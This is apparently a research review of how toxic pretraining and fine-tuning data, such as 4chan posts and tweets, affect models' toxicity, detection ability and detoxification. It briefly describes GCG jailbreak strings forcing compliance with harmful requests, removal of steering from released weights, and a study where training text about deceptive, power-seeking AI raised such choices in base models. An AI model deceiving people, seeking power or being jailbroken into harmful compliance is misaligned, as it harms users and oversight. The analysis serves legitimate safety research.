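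To test how well the models recognize toxic text, Longpre and colleagues used ToxiGen and two other collections. Social Bias Frames contains posts with offensive implications, and DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool an automated detector. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. With the strictest filter on C4, the ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Most of the decline was on two rounds of DynaHate, where scores fell from 89.0% to 82.1% and from 84.2% to 75.6%.

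Filtering reduced toxic output more than it reduced the models' ability to recognise toxic text. At a cut-off of 0.5, toxic output on C4 fell by 35% and recognition by less than 2%. Only the strictest filter caused a serious loss of recognition, and on the Pile that loss was only 2.7%. C4's word list reduced recognition as much as the 0.5 cut-off did, but toxic output by only 25.6%. Welbl and colleagues had found a similar loss of recognition in 2021, when they trained toxicity classifiers on their models' internal states. The F1 score was 0.73 for their most heavily filtered model and 0.78 for the unfiltered one.

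Fine-tuning may have hidden part of the loss. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on labelled examples before the test, enough to teach it many insults it had missed in pretraining. A developer who asks a model to spot abuse without giving it examples might see a larger gap. Longpre and colleagues did not test this, though they suspected results with and without fine-tuning would be strongly correlated.

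They advised developers who want good recognition to use an inverse filter, because the inverse-filter model did best on every test among the models with toxicity filters. The evidence for that advice is thin. The model trained on the best-quality 46% of C4 matched or beat the inverse-filter model on three of the four tests and was 0.1 points behind on the fourth, so extra toxic text was evidently not the only way to improve recognition.

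### Single runs and a shared classifier

Training is expensive, and the team trained each model only once. They report scores for unfiltered C4 twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, which accidentally gives a measure of the noise. On Social Bias Frames, the first score is 91.2% and the second is 93.1%. The inverse toxicity filter scored 93.2%, which is 2.0 points above the first score but only 0.1 above the second. The losses from strict filtering are more reliable, since they grew as the cut-off fell and appeared in both corpora.

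The same problem affects a surprising result about quality. All the quality filters on C4 increased toxic output, by 7% to 11%, and so did the inverse filter, which removed the best documents instead of the worst. Using the other set of scores for unfiltered C4 as the baseline cuts these increases roughly in half. The unfiltered model may have happened to score low when the team measured it beside the quality filters.

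Because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, the 52% reduction in toxic output probably overstates the fall in abuse. Human ratings suggest that filtering does reduce it. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets, people rated the toxicity of the unfiltered model's continuations at about 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the strictest filtering, the averages were 0.02 for prompts in African American English and 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English. These figures are rough, with 100 samples per setting, but they show a reduction, as Perspective's scores do. They cannot confirm the size of the reduction that Longpre and colleagues measured in different models.

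The recognition results depend less on Perspective, because people labelled the texts in Social Bias Frames and DynaHate. Perspective may still have affected these results indirectly if the filters removed harmless writing about the groups that hate speech targets. A model trained on less of that writing could be worse at distinguishing an attack on a group from a neutral remark, even if its training data contained many insults.

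### OPT-175B and HateBERT

Meta had noticed the link between producing and recognising abuse a year earlier, in a model more than a hundred times as large. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model built to match GPT-3. Its training text included long comment threads from Reddit. On 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM.

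OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at judging whether a statement was racist or sexist. Without examples, its F1 score was 0.667 and GPT-3's was 0.628. With a few examples and a choice of "yes", "no" or "neither", the scores were 0.812 and 0.672. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on unmoderated social media text had made the model more likely both to write abuse and to detect it.

They ran no experiment to check this, and GPT-3 is a poor control because it had different training text and they reached it through a commercial service that may have added its own safety controls. In a yes-or-no version of the test, GPT-3 scored 0.354 with a few examples, far below its score with none, which suggests a problem with the set-up. Longpre's experiments do not answer the question either. Removing the Pile's "social" sources changed toxic output and recognition by less than half a percent,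 but those sources made up about 1% of the corpus and were mostly subtitles, chat logs, emails and a technology news site.

*HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) was the most direct attempt to improve recognition by training on abusive text. It continued the pretraining of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks in sentences. The training made 100 passes through 1.48 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. BERT's top suggestions for completing a sentence beginning "Women are" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were three insults to women's intelligence.

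They then fine-tuned both models on three collections of tweets and averaged the results of five runs. HateBERT raised the F1 score from 0.727 to 0.765 on a test of abuse aimed at people, and from 0.480 to 0.516 on a test of hate speech against migrants and women. On a broader test of offensive language, the change from 0.803 to 0.809 was within the variation between runs.

The improvement did not always carry over to other tests. When Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hate speech against migrants and women and tested them on the other two collections, HateBERT scored about three points lower than BERT on both. It scored slightly higher in the other four combinations of training and test collections.

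HateBERT also lacks a control corpus. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so training on any large set of Reddit comments might have helped it handle Twitter's slang and short messages. Only about 17% of the messages from the banned communities contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. A second model trained on the same number of messages from ordinary communities would have separated the effect of exposure to abuse from the effect of exposure to informal writing.

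### Has anyone repeated the experiment at a larger scale?

These studies, from 2021 to 2023, tested models that predate the current generation of assistants. Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers favour the ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic output later, but they did not test this by post-training their own models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their full series of toxicity-filter experiments with larger models. Beam, the open-weight model from 2026, has more than 300 times as many parameters as the models in their study.

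The closest evidence on the effect of model size comes from medical text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that small models trained without medical text were worse at recognising it, and that the gap closed as the models grew. If abuse worked the same way, a large model trained without abusive text would recognise it almost as well as one trained with it. But abuse is harder to classify than medical text, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

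*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives another reason not to generalise between dangerous knowledge and toxicity. It found that removing text related to biological threats from the training data kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, even when someone later tampered with the model. The paper speculates that filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxicity, because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce toxic text.

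The advantage of quality filters may also depend on scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered web text eventually outperformed those trained on any filtered version of it. Longpre and colleagues trained all their large models for the same length of time, so they could not have seen such a reversal. The 2026 filters removed repetitive and low-quality text, so the paper does not show whether longer training would also change the results for toxicity.

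No one will be able to repeat the experiment exactly once Jigsaw closes Perspective. A new team would have to use another classifier, and a cut-off of 0.3 on its scale would remove different documents.

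## Adding 4chan to pretraining: the Olmo-1B experiment

Longpre's team advised developers to keep enough toxic text in pretraining for a model to recognise abuse, and to reduce toxic output afterwards, but they didn't test the second step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained small models with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for abuse, then used several methods to make the models less toxic. They report that 4chan text makes a base model more toxic but also makes the toxicity easier to remove, so the treated model ends up less toxic than one trained only on clean text.

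### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers define a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for French, the more the model treats the text as French. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

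Overlap matters when a developer wants to suppress a concept. Suppose $v$ is the direction for toxicity and $u$ the direction for an unrelated concept, both of length 1. Moving the activations $a$ against toxicity by an amount $\alpha$ changes the reading for the other concept too:

$$(a - \alpha v)\cdot u = a \cdot u - \alpha\,(v \cdot u)$$

The other concept shifts along with toxicity if their directions overlap, and stays unchanged if they are at right angles ($v \cdot u = 0$). Li et al. suspected that a concept that is rare in the training data shares its direction with more common ones. If so, a model trained on a carefully cleaned corpus would have a poorly separated concept of toxicity, and suppressing it strongly would damage other abilities.

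The experiment also had a practical motivation. Earlier research had found that post-training tends to bypass a model's mechanisms for writing abuse but leave them in place, so later training can reactivate them. If developers can't remove these mechanisms, they might do better to make them easy to locate.

To measure overlap, the team defined the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

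$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The value is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for a direction that lies on the same line as another. The absolute value is there because two exactly opposite directions also interfere with each other completely. When $N$ directions share $M$ dimensions and $N$ is larger than $M$, some entanglement is unavoidable:

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

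Twelve directions in four dimensions have 144 products $v_i \cdot v_j$, counting each direction with itself, and the squares of these products always add up to at least $N^2/M = 36$. The 12 products of a direction with itself are each 1, so the other 132 squares add up to at least 24, or 0.182 on average. The largest of these squares is at least as big as the average, so the largest product between different directions is at least $\sqrt{0.182} \approx 0.43$ in absolute value. Twelve directions cannot be spread evenly enough in four dimensions to reach this limit, and the best possible arrangement gives 0.5.

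### The toy model

These numbers come from a toy experiment in which the team trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each model's internal representation had only four numbers. The training text came from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which repeats the same four symbols in a different order. Each chain can start at any of the four symbols, so there are 12 distinct sequences, and the team treated each one as a feature. They made one chain rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture.

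The features of the common chains had an entanglement of about 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. The features of the rare chain were even more entangled when the chain supplied little data, but their entanglement fell sharply as its share grew. This supports the idea that rare concepts are poorly separated, though the toy model's four-dimensional network is much more crowded than a real one, and more data only brought the rare chain's entanglement down to about the level of the common chains.

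*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from real models. It covers 25 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries, and tests whether a simple linear formula for each kind can change a model's answer, for example by making it name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. The success rate correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a fact's two terms appeared together in the pretraining text. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula worked almost every time once the terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about 4,000. It made no difference whether those appearances came early or late in training.

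If a threshold like this applied to toxicity, it would weaken the case for adding toxic text to a large corpus. Even after filtering, trillions of tokens of web text contain far more than 4,000 insults, so the corpus would already have enough. But toxicity is a much broader concept than any single fact, and Merullo and colleagues deliberately left non-factual associations for later work.

### Clean text held constant

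For the main experiment, Li's team trained Olmo-1B, a small language model whose design and training code are public, from scratch on a mix of C4 and posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. C4 is the web corpus already filtered to remove pages containing listed bad words. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The team trained two models on each mixture with different random seeds, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They set the maximum at 25% so that the best share would fall within the range, and didn't mean it as a recommendation.

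Every model trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, with the 4chan text added to it. The total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, so the model with the most 4chan text also trained on 28% more text overall.

On MMLU, a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly raised scores. The extra tokens might explain this, so the team also compared checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) that had all seen the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, rose gradually to 32.8% at a share of 20%, and fell back to 31.4% at 25%. In this comparison, the models with more 4chan text did no worse, even though they had seen less C4. But all these scores are close to chance, so they had little room to fall.

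The average score on eight other tests of reading and common sense was 51% or 52% for every mixture, but some individual scores varied erratically. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the score was 58% without 4chan text, 50% at a share of 10% and 57% at 20%. No plausible effect of 4chan text would produce that pattern, which suggests that differences of one or two points on MMLU could also be chance.

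### Reading toxicity from the model's activations

When the team asked the models whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. This agrees with what Longpre's team found by filtering. The Olmo-1B experiment also used linear probes to test whether the models' internal concept of toxicity had changed.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, a list of numbers, as input. It learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers, and predicts "toxic" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers treat the direction defined by these weights as the model's direction for toxicity. If such a simple classifier works well, toxicity must already be fairly distinct in the activations.

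Olmo-1B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a small unit that brings in information from earlier tokens. The team trained a separate probe for each of the 384 heads on four-fifths of 8,960 human-labelled ToxiGen statements and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more than the average because the later steering experiments change only the most accurate heads.

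The confidence interval describes variation among the heads of two models. It doesn't show how much the average would vary if someone trained the same two models again. The team also used probe accuracy as a substitute for measuring entanglement in Olmo-1B, but a probe can become more accurate without its direction moving away from those of other concepts.

They also looked for the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic for the C4 model and about 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". If the directions used for steering also pick up words for minorities, steering may partly work by making a model avoid naming them. Perspective, which overrates the toxicity of sentences that name minorities, would score that as an improvement.

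### Steering the models away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it generates text, without further training. The team used a version called inference-time intervention. They selected the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate and, at each new token, shifted the activations of those heads away from toxicity. They used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

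They also tried a plain instruction to be respectful and unbiased, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable. For each model and method, they collected continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored them with Perspective from 0 to 100. To check general ability, they measured loss on a sample of OpenWebText.

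The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose pretraining text was 10% 4chan. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
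| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, especially on RealToxicityPrompts. With each treatment, it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment. Weak steering reduced its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3, but reduced the C4 model's only from 41.4 to 36.3. The steered 4chan model's results were also better than those of two methods that label the toxicity of pretraining text. Steering worked best on the model with 10% 4chan text. With larger shares, the steered models were more toxic, though still less toxic than the C4 model.

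### The same comparison at equal loss

Comparing the models at the same steering strength favours the 4chan model, because medium and strong steering also damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 46%, compared with about 24% for the C4 model. As a model's text becomes more broken, it contains fewer recognisable insults, so some of the drop in toxicity at the strongest setting may come mostly from this damage rather than from control.

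It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity when steering has reduced their general ability by the same amount. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. If the C4 model's score changes linearly with loss between the medium and strong settings, it would be about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, leaving the 4chan model an advantage of only about 0.4 points. With weak steering, the same calculation gives the 4chan model an advantage of about four points.

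The 4chan model still has the advantage on ToxiGen. At a loss of 2.85, the C4 model would score about 21, against 8.2 for the 4chan model. This may be partly because the team trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, so the resulting directions suit that kind of text especially well. RealToxicityPrompts is probably the better guide to how steering would work on other text.

The losses also raise a problem for the proposed mechanism. If 4chan text had given toxicity its own direction, steering along it should have done less damage to everything else. Weak steering raised the loss of both models equally, but medium and strong steering raised it about twice as much in the 4chan model. This may be because the same setting shifted the 4chan model more, for example if its activations varied more along the toxicity direction. Measuring how much that direction overlaps with others in Olmo-1B would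 help settle the question.

Li's team also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance, and strong steering is again the setting where the 4chan model had lost far more of its general ability than the C4 model.

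### Why DPO is the better evidence

The objection about loss does not apply to DPO, because the two models had almost identical losses after it, 2.73 for the 4chan model and 2.71 for the C4 model. The 4chan model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the C4 model 29.7. On ToxiGen, they scored 27.5 and 38.9. The result was similar with 15% 4chan text, so it doesn't depend on one particular mixture. The instruction in the prompt had a smaller effect of the same kind, and the two models' losses were equal.

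After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model had an advantage of only about two points on each test, which is small enough to be noise. Even so, this ordinary fine-tuning removed all the extra toxicity that 4chan had added, including a 15-point gap on RealToxicityPrompts.

It is unclear why DPO helped one model so much and the other hardly at all. The preference data, UltraFeedback, mostly concerns the helpfulness and accuracy of answers, so any reduction in toxicity was a side effect. Perhaps a model that already distinguishes abusive from civil text learns more from answers that differ partly in tone. The team did not examine the DPO models' activations, which might have shown whether this is true.

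### Missing controls and small scale

As with HateBERT, the experiment lacks a comparison model trained on the same amount of text from a civil forum. The 4chan model trained on more text than the C4 model, and the extra text was informal conversation as well as abuse, so either the extra training or the informal style could have helped with detoxification. The equal-token check doesn't rule out an effect of extra training, because it covers only MMLU. More training in general is an unlikely explanation, since the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text was slightly higher than the C4 model's, but the informal style is harder to rule out.

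Perspective was the only tool used to score the models' output, and it tends to miss politely worded hatred. A low score could therefore mean that a steered model had stopped being hateful or only that it had stopped swearing. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations would have helped to distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues write that their results "give a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. They also advise developers to determine the best share of toxic text by experiment, which is more defensible. Olmo-1B trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, while Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in total. A tenth of Beam's corpus would be about 2.4 trillion tokens, more than 400 times the largest amount of 4chan text in the experiment. Even if that much toxic text existed, a large model would probably need a much smaller share to learn the concept.

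Developers who publish a steered model's weights also take a risk, because anyone who downloads the model can turn the steering off. The model scored 31 on RealToxicityPrompts with steering and 46 without it.

### Has anyone reproduced the result?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with another model or another source of toxic text. Several studies from 2026 cite it and report similar results, but they used different kinds of text.

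Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text that a classifier had judged safe. For the others, rewritten versions of harmful pages, with warnings or refusals, were added from the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often. This fits the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, but the lack of warnings and refusals in that model's training data could alone explain the result.

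Their probe results complicate the theory, because a more distinct concept of harm did not reliably make a model safer. Safe and harmful text were easiest to tell apart in the activations of models that saw the rewritten pages from the beginning, but under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that first saw the pages after 20% or 60% of pretraining. A more distinct concept helped most when the researchers used a sampling method that discards continuations the model itself classifies as likely to be harmful. Activation steering also depends on the model's internal concept, which may be why adding 4chan text affected steering so strongly.

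Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power made the base model choose such actions more often. But after identical post-training, it chose them less often than a model trained without the added text. They suggest this may be the effect Li's team described. They trained each model only once. When they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

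Removing some kinds of unwanted text seems to make models easier to control later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained models of 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models that had never seen medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The paper explains that such a model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would not work for abuse, which shares its words with harmless text. When the researchers removed whole medical documents instead of just the medical words, the models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

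### The last text before post-training

Li's team varied the amount of 4chan text in a model's training data but not when the model was trained on it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested timing with a billion-parameter model from a later Olmo series. From a copy trained on 49 billion tokens, they made six versions, each trained on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same DPO.

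After fine-tuning, the versions behaved almost identically. DPO then made them refuse less often, because its data rewarded helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version that had last trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the version that had last trained on safety text. With reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead of DPO, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Similarly, the models in the 4chan experiment differed little after supervised fine-tuning but a great deal after DPO. A developer who compares two models only after fine-tuning could miss a difference that appears in the next stage.

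Most of the benefit disappeared when the models trained on safety text first and ordinary web text second. On one set of harmful requests, DPO then lowered refusal by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 when the safety text came last. If the same is true of 4chan text, its effect could depend on whether the model still sees it near the end of pretraining.

The protection also shrank with more earlier training, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points (within the variation between runs) after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The version trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier rated its answers as at most slightly less harmful than those of the version trained on web pages.

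*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to a risk in the opposite direction. It mixed varying amounts of specialised music text into pretraining, then trained every model on more of it. After this, the models predicted music text about equally well, but when they were trained further on chemistry text, those that had seen music text in pretraining retained more of it. If abusive writing is as persistent, a model pretrained on 4chan could stay polite after DPO but become abusive again when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models further, so they could not have seen this effect.

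## Further training of finished models on 4chan posts and popular tweets

Hobbyists have further trained finished models on posts from 4chan's politics board, which Li's team mixed into pretraining data. A university team has further trained finished models on tweets. The hobbyists compared their models only with the originals. The university team also trained models on other text for comparison, and found that further training damages models considerably even when the text is clean.

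### GPT-4chan and its truthfulness score

In 2022 the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher described in *GPT-4chan* how he had further trained GPT-J, EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter model, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. He trained the model for one pass through the posts, which number more than 134 million according to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022).

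Kilcher warned that the model would very likely produce racism, sexism and antisemitism. He reported that it beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Fortune (2022) quotes his video: "fine-tuning on 4chan officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, explained why this is wrong. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4chan got 22.5% of questions right, about the same as the 22.6% expected from guessing. GPT-J and GPT-3 did slightly worse than guessing because the wrong options are misconceptions that both had learned from the web. Training on 4chan probably removed some of these misconceptions from GPT-J and made its answers more random. The Gradient suggests that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more.

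GPT-4chan also did better when it answered in its own words. But the benchmark counts an irrelevant joke as truthful because it contains no false claim. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers automatically, and it had probably been trained on few answers in the style of 4chan. According to Fortune, Kilcher admitted that the benchmark might be flawed.

He had a more plausible use for the model, which was detecting toxic text. For a text $x$, he compared its probability under the two models:

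$$\log p_{\text{GPT-4chan}}(x) - \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(x)$$

The difference is positive when the 4chan model assigns the text a higher probability than the original model does. Kilcher called the first results promising but gave no figures. The method would presumably also flag harmless posts written in the board's slang and miss contempt expressed in formal English.

### The bots and the public release

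Kilcher used the model to run bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board within a few days, without telling its users. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access.

In *Decision to Post*, on the site's forum, KCramer accepted training a model on 4chan text and testing it, but objected to letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, added that the people who read the posts, many of them teenagers, had not consented to an experiment. She proposed that researchers apply for access to such models, as they do for some medical datasets. Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that freely available models such as GPT-2 could not also cause. The Gradient replied that a ready-made model saves an abuser the work of building one.

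Hugging Face's chief executive disapproved of the bots but at first kept the model available, partly because it had exposed the limits of TruthfulQA. Liang and Reich (2022), of Stanford University, then wrote a statement condemning the deployment, which 360 people had signed by July 5. They accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. The dispute was therefore mostly about the bots and the open release, rather than how 4chan text affects a model's abilities.

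### Yotsuba, a newer model trained on the same board

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, released in 2026, repeats the idea with a much stronger starting model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The developers trained it further on more than two million threads from the same collection and ran 14 tests before and after. It did worse on 12 of them. The table gives a selection, in percent.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
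|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (Minerva MATH) | 36.3 | 27.8 | −8.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.3 | 48.5 | −7.8 |
| Harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro) | 48.7 | 44.4 | −4.3 |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 79.8 | 75.9 | −3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.3 | 72.4 | −1.8 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 36.3 | 37.5 | +1.2 |
| Moral judgements (ETHICS) | 63.5 | 64.7 | +1.2 |

The gain on GPQA is about five questions, which could easily be due to chance. The loss on MMLU is small but probably real, since that test has far more questions. 4chan text did not lower MMLU scores in the Olmo-1B experiment, but those models' scores could not have fallen much, and their training data mixed the posts with several times as much clean text.

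The developers did not train a second copy of Qwen on the same amount of ordinary text, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in performance is due to 4chan. Performance in mathematics may have dropped the most just because the new text contained hardly any mathematics.

Unlike Kilcher, they give the model's weights only to researchers and safety teams whose identity they can verify, and they forbid showing its output to people who have not agreed to see it.

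### Why did one score rise and the other fall?

frzr-labs suggest that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made their model worse at choosing facts. That may be part of the explanation, but the two models also started on opposite sides of the score that an ignorant model would get.

The tests used different scoring rules. Kilcher's widely quoted figure counts how often the model ranks the one correct option first. Yotsuba's score comes from a version with several true answers $T$ and several false answers $F$ to each question $q$, and measures the share of probability that the model gives to the true ones:

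$$\frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in F} p(a \mid q)}$$

A model can score nearly 50% on this version of TruthfulQA even if it has learned almost no facts. *gpt-Youtube*, by the hobbyist breadlicker45, lists the scores of a model trained on 180,000 YouTube comments. The model scored 23.5% on MMLU, slightly below guessing, but 48.6% on TruthfulQA, about the same as Yotsuba's 48.5%.

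If further training erases some of what a model has learned, it should push scores towards the level of ignorance from either side. GPT-J's score rose from below that level, and Qwen's fell from above it. But lost knowledge can't fully explain Yotsuba's score, because Yotsuba still answers 72% of MMLU questions correctly. It may have learned to prefer the false answers, as its developers think. It may also have learned to prefer blunt wording. The formula uses the probability of each answer's exact wording, so training on millions of 4chan posts could make a careful, qualified sentence less probable without changing what the model would say if asked directly.

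The missing images are a weaker explanation. Many 4chan threads are about a picture, and the replies make no sense without it. Yotsuba's developers kept these threads to have more text. They think this made the model's writing less coherent, and it may have lowered some scores. But GPT-J also learned from text alone, so the missing images do not explain why its score rose.

### Assistant_Pepe

Some hobbyists claim that 4chan data makes a model more intelligent. *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to be helpful, crude and less positive. It scored 35.3 for intelligence on a public leaderboard for uncensored models, compared with 30.9 for Meta's own assistant version. AI-Radar reports a similar claim for an earlier eight-billion-parameter model, which outperformed the Nvidia model it was based on.

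This is weak evidence, because the developer reports no comparison model trained on the same data without the 4chan text. The gain could come from the other training data, or from fewer refusals if the leaderboard counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

The developer was more impressed by the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to two trick questions: how a man without limbs washes his hands, and whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model answered both correctly at the first attempt, although neither was in its training data. But the developer had made several versions and chose this one because it did well on such puzzles. If each of five versions had a 20% chance of answering both questions correctly, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data never got both right.

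### Tweets as "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used the kind of control that these projects lack. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people. They hypothesized that further training on such content causes a lasting decline in a language model.

The junk and control tweets came from a pool of a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023, and junk had two definitions. Under the engagement definition, junk tweets were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, retweets, replies or quotes. Under the content definition, the model GPT-4o-mini classified conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and boastful lifestyle posts as junk, and accurate, thoughtful tweets as controls. Its labels matched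 the consensus of three human annotators 76% of the time. Each set of junk or control tweets had 1.22 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels.

The team trained four finished assistants, Llama 3 8B and three versions of Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these sets and on mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% junk. Each model made three passes through the tweets. It then received supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions with answers, because training on raw tweets makes an assistant worse at following instructions. The models not trained on tweets received the same fine-tuning, so it cannot explain how they differ from the others.

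The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions that the model has to work through step by step. In the long-context test, RULER, the model has to find and combine details scattered through a long text. The safety score is GPT-4o's rating of how harmful the model's answers to dangerous requests are. The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice test of how the model would act in everyday situations. All scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better for the safety and psychopathy scores.

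| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Long context | Harmful answers | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Short, popular tweets (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Long, unpopular tweets (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Sensational tweets (junk) | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| High-quality tweets (control) | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 | 25.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | – |
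| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | – |

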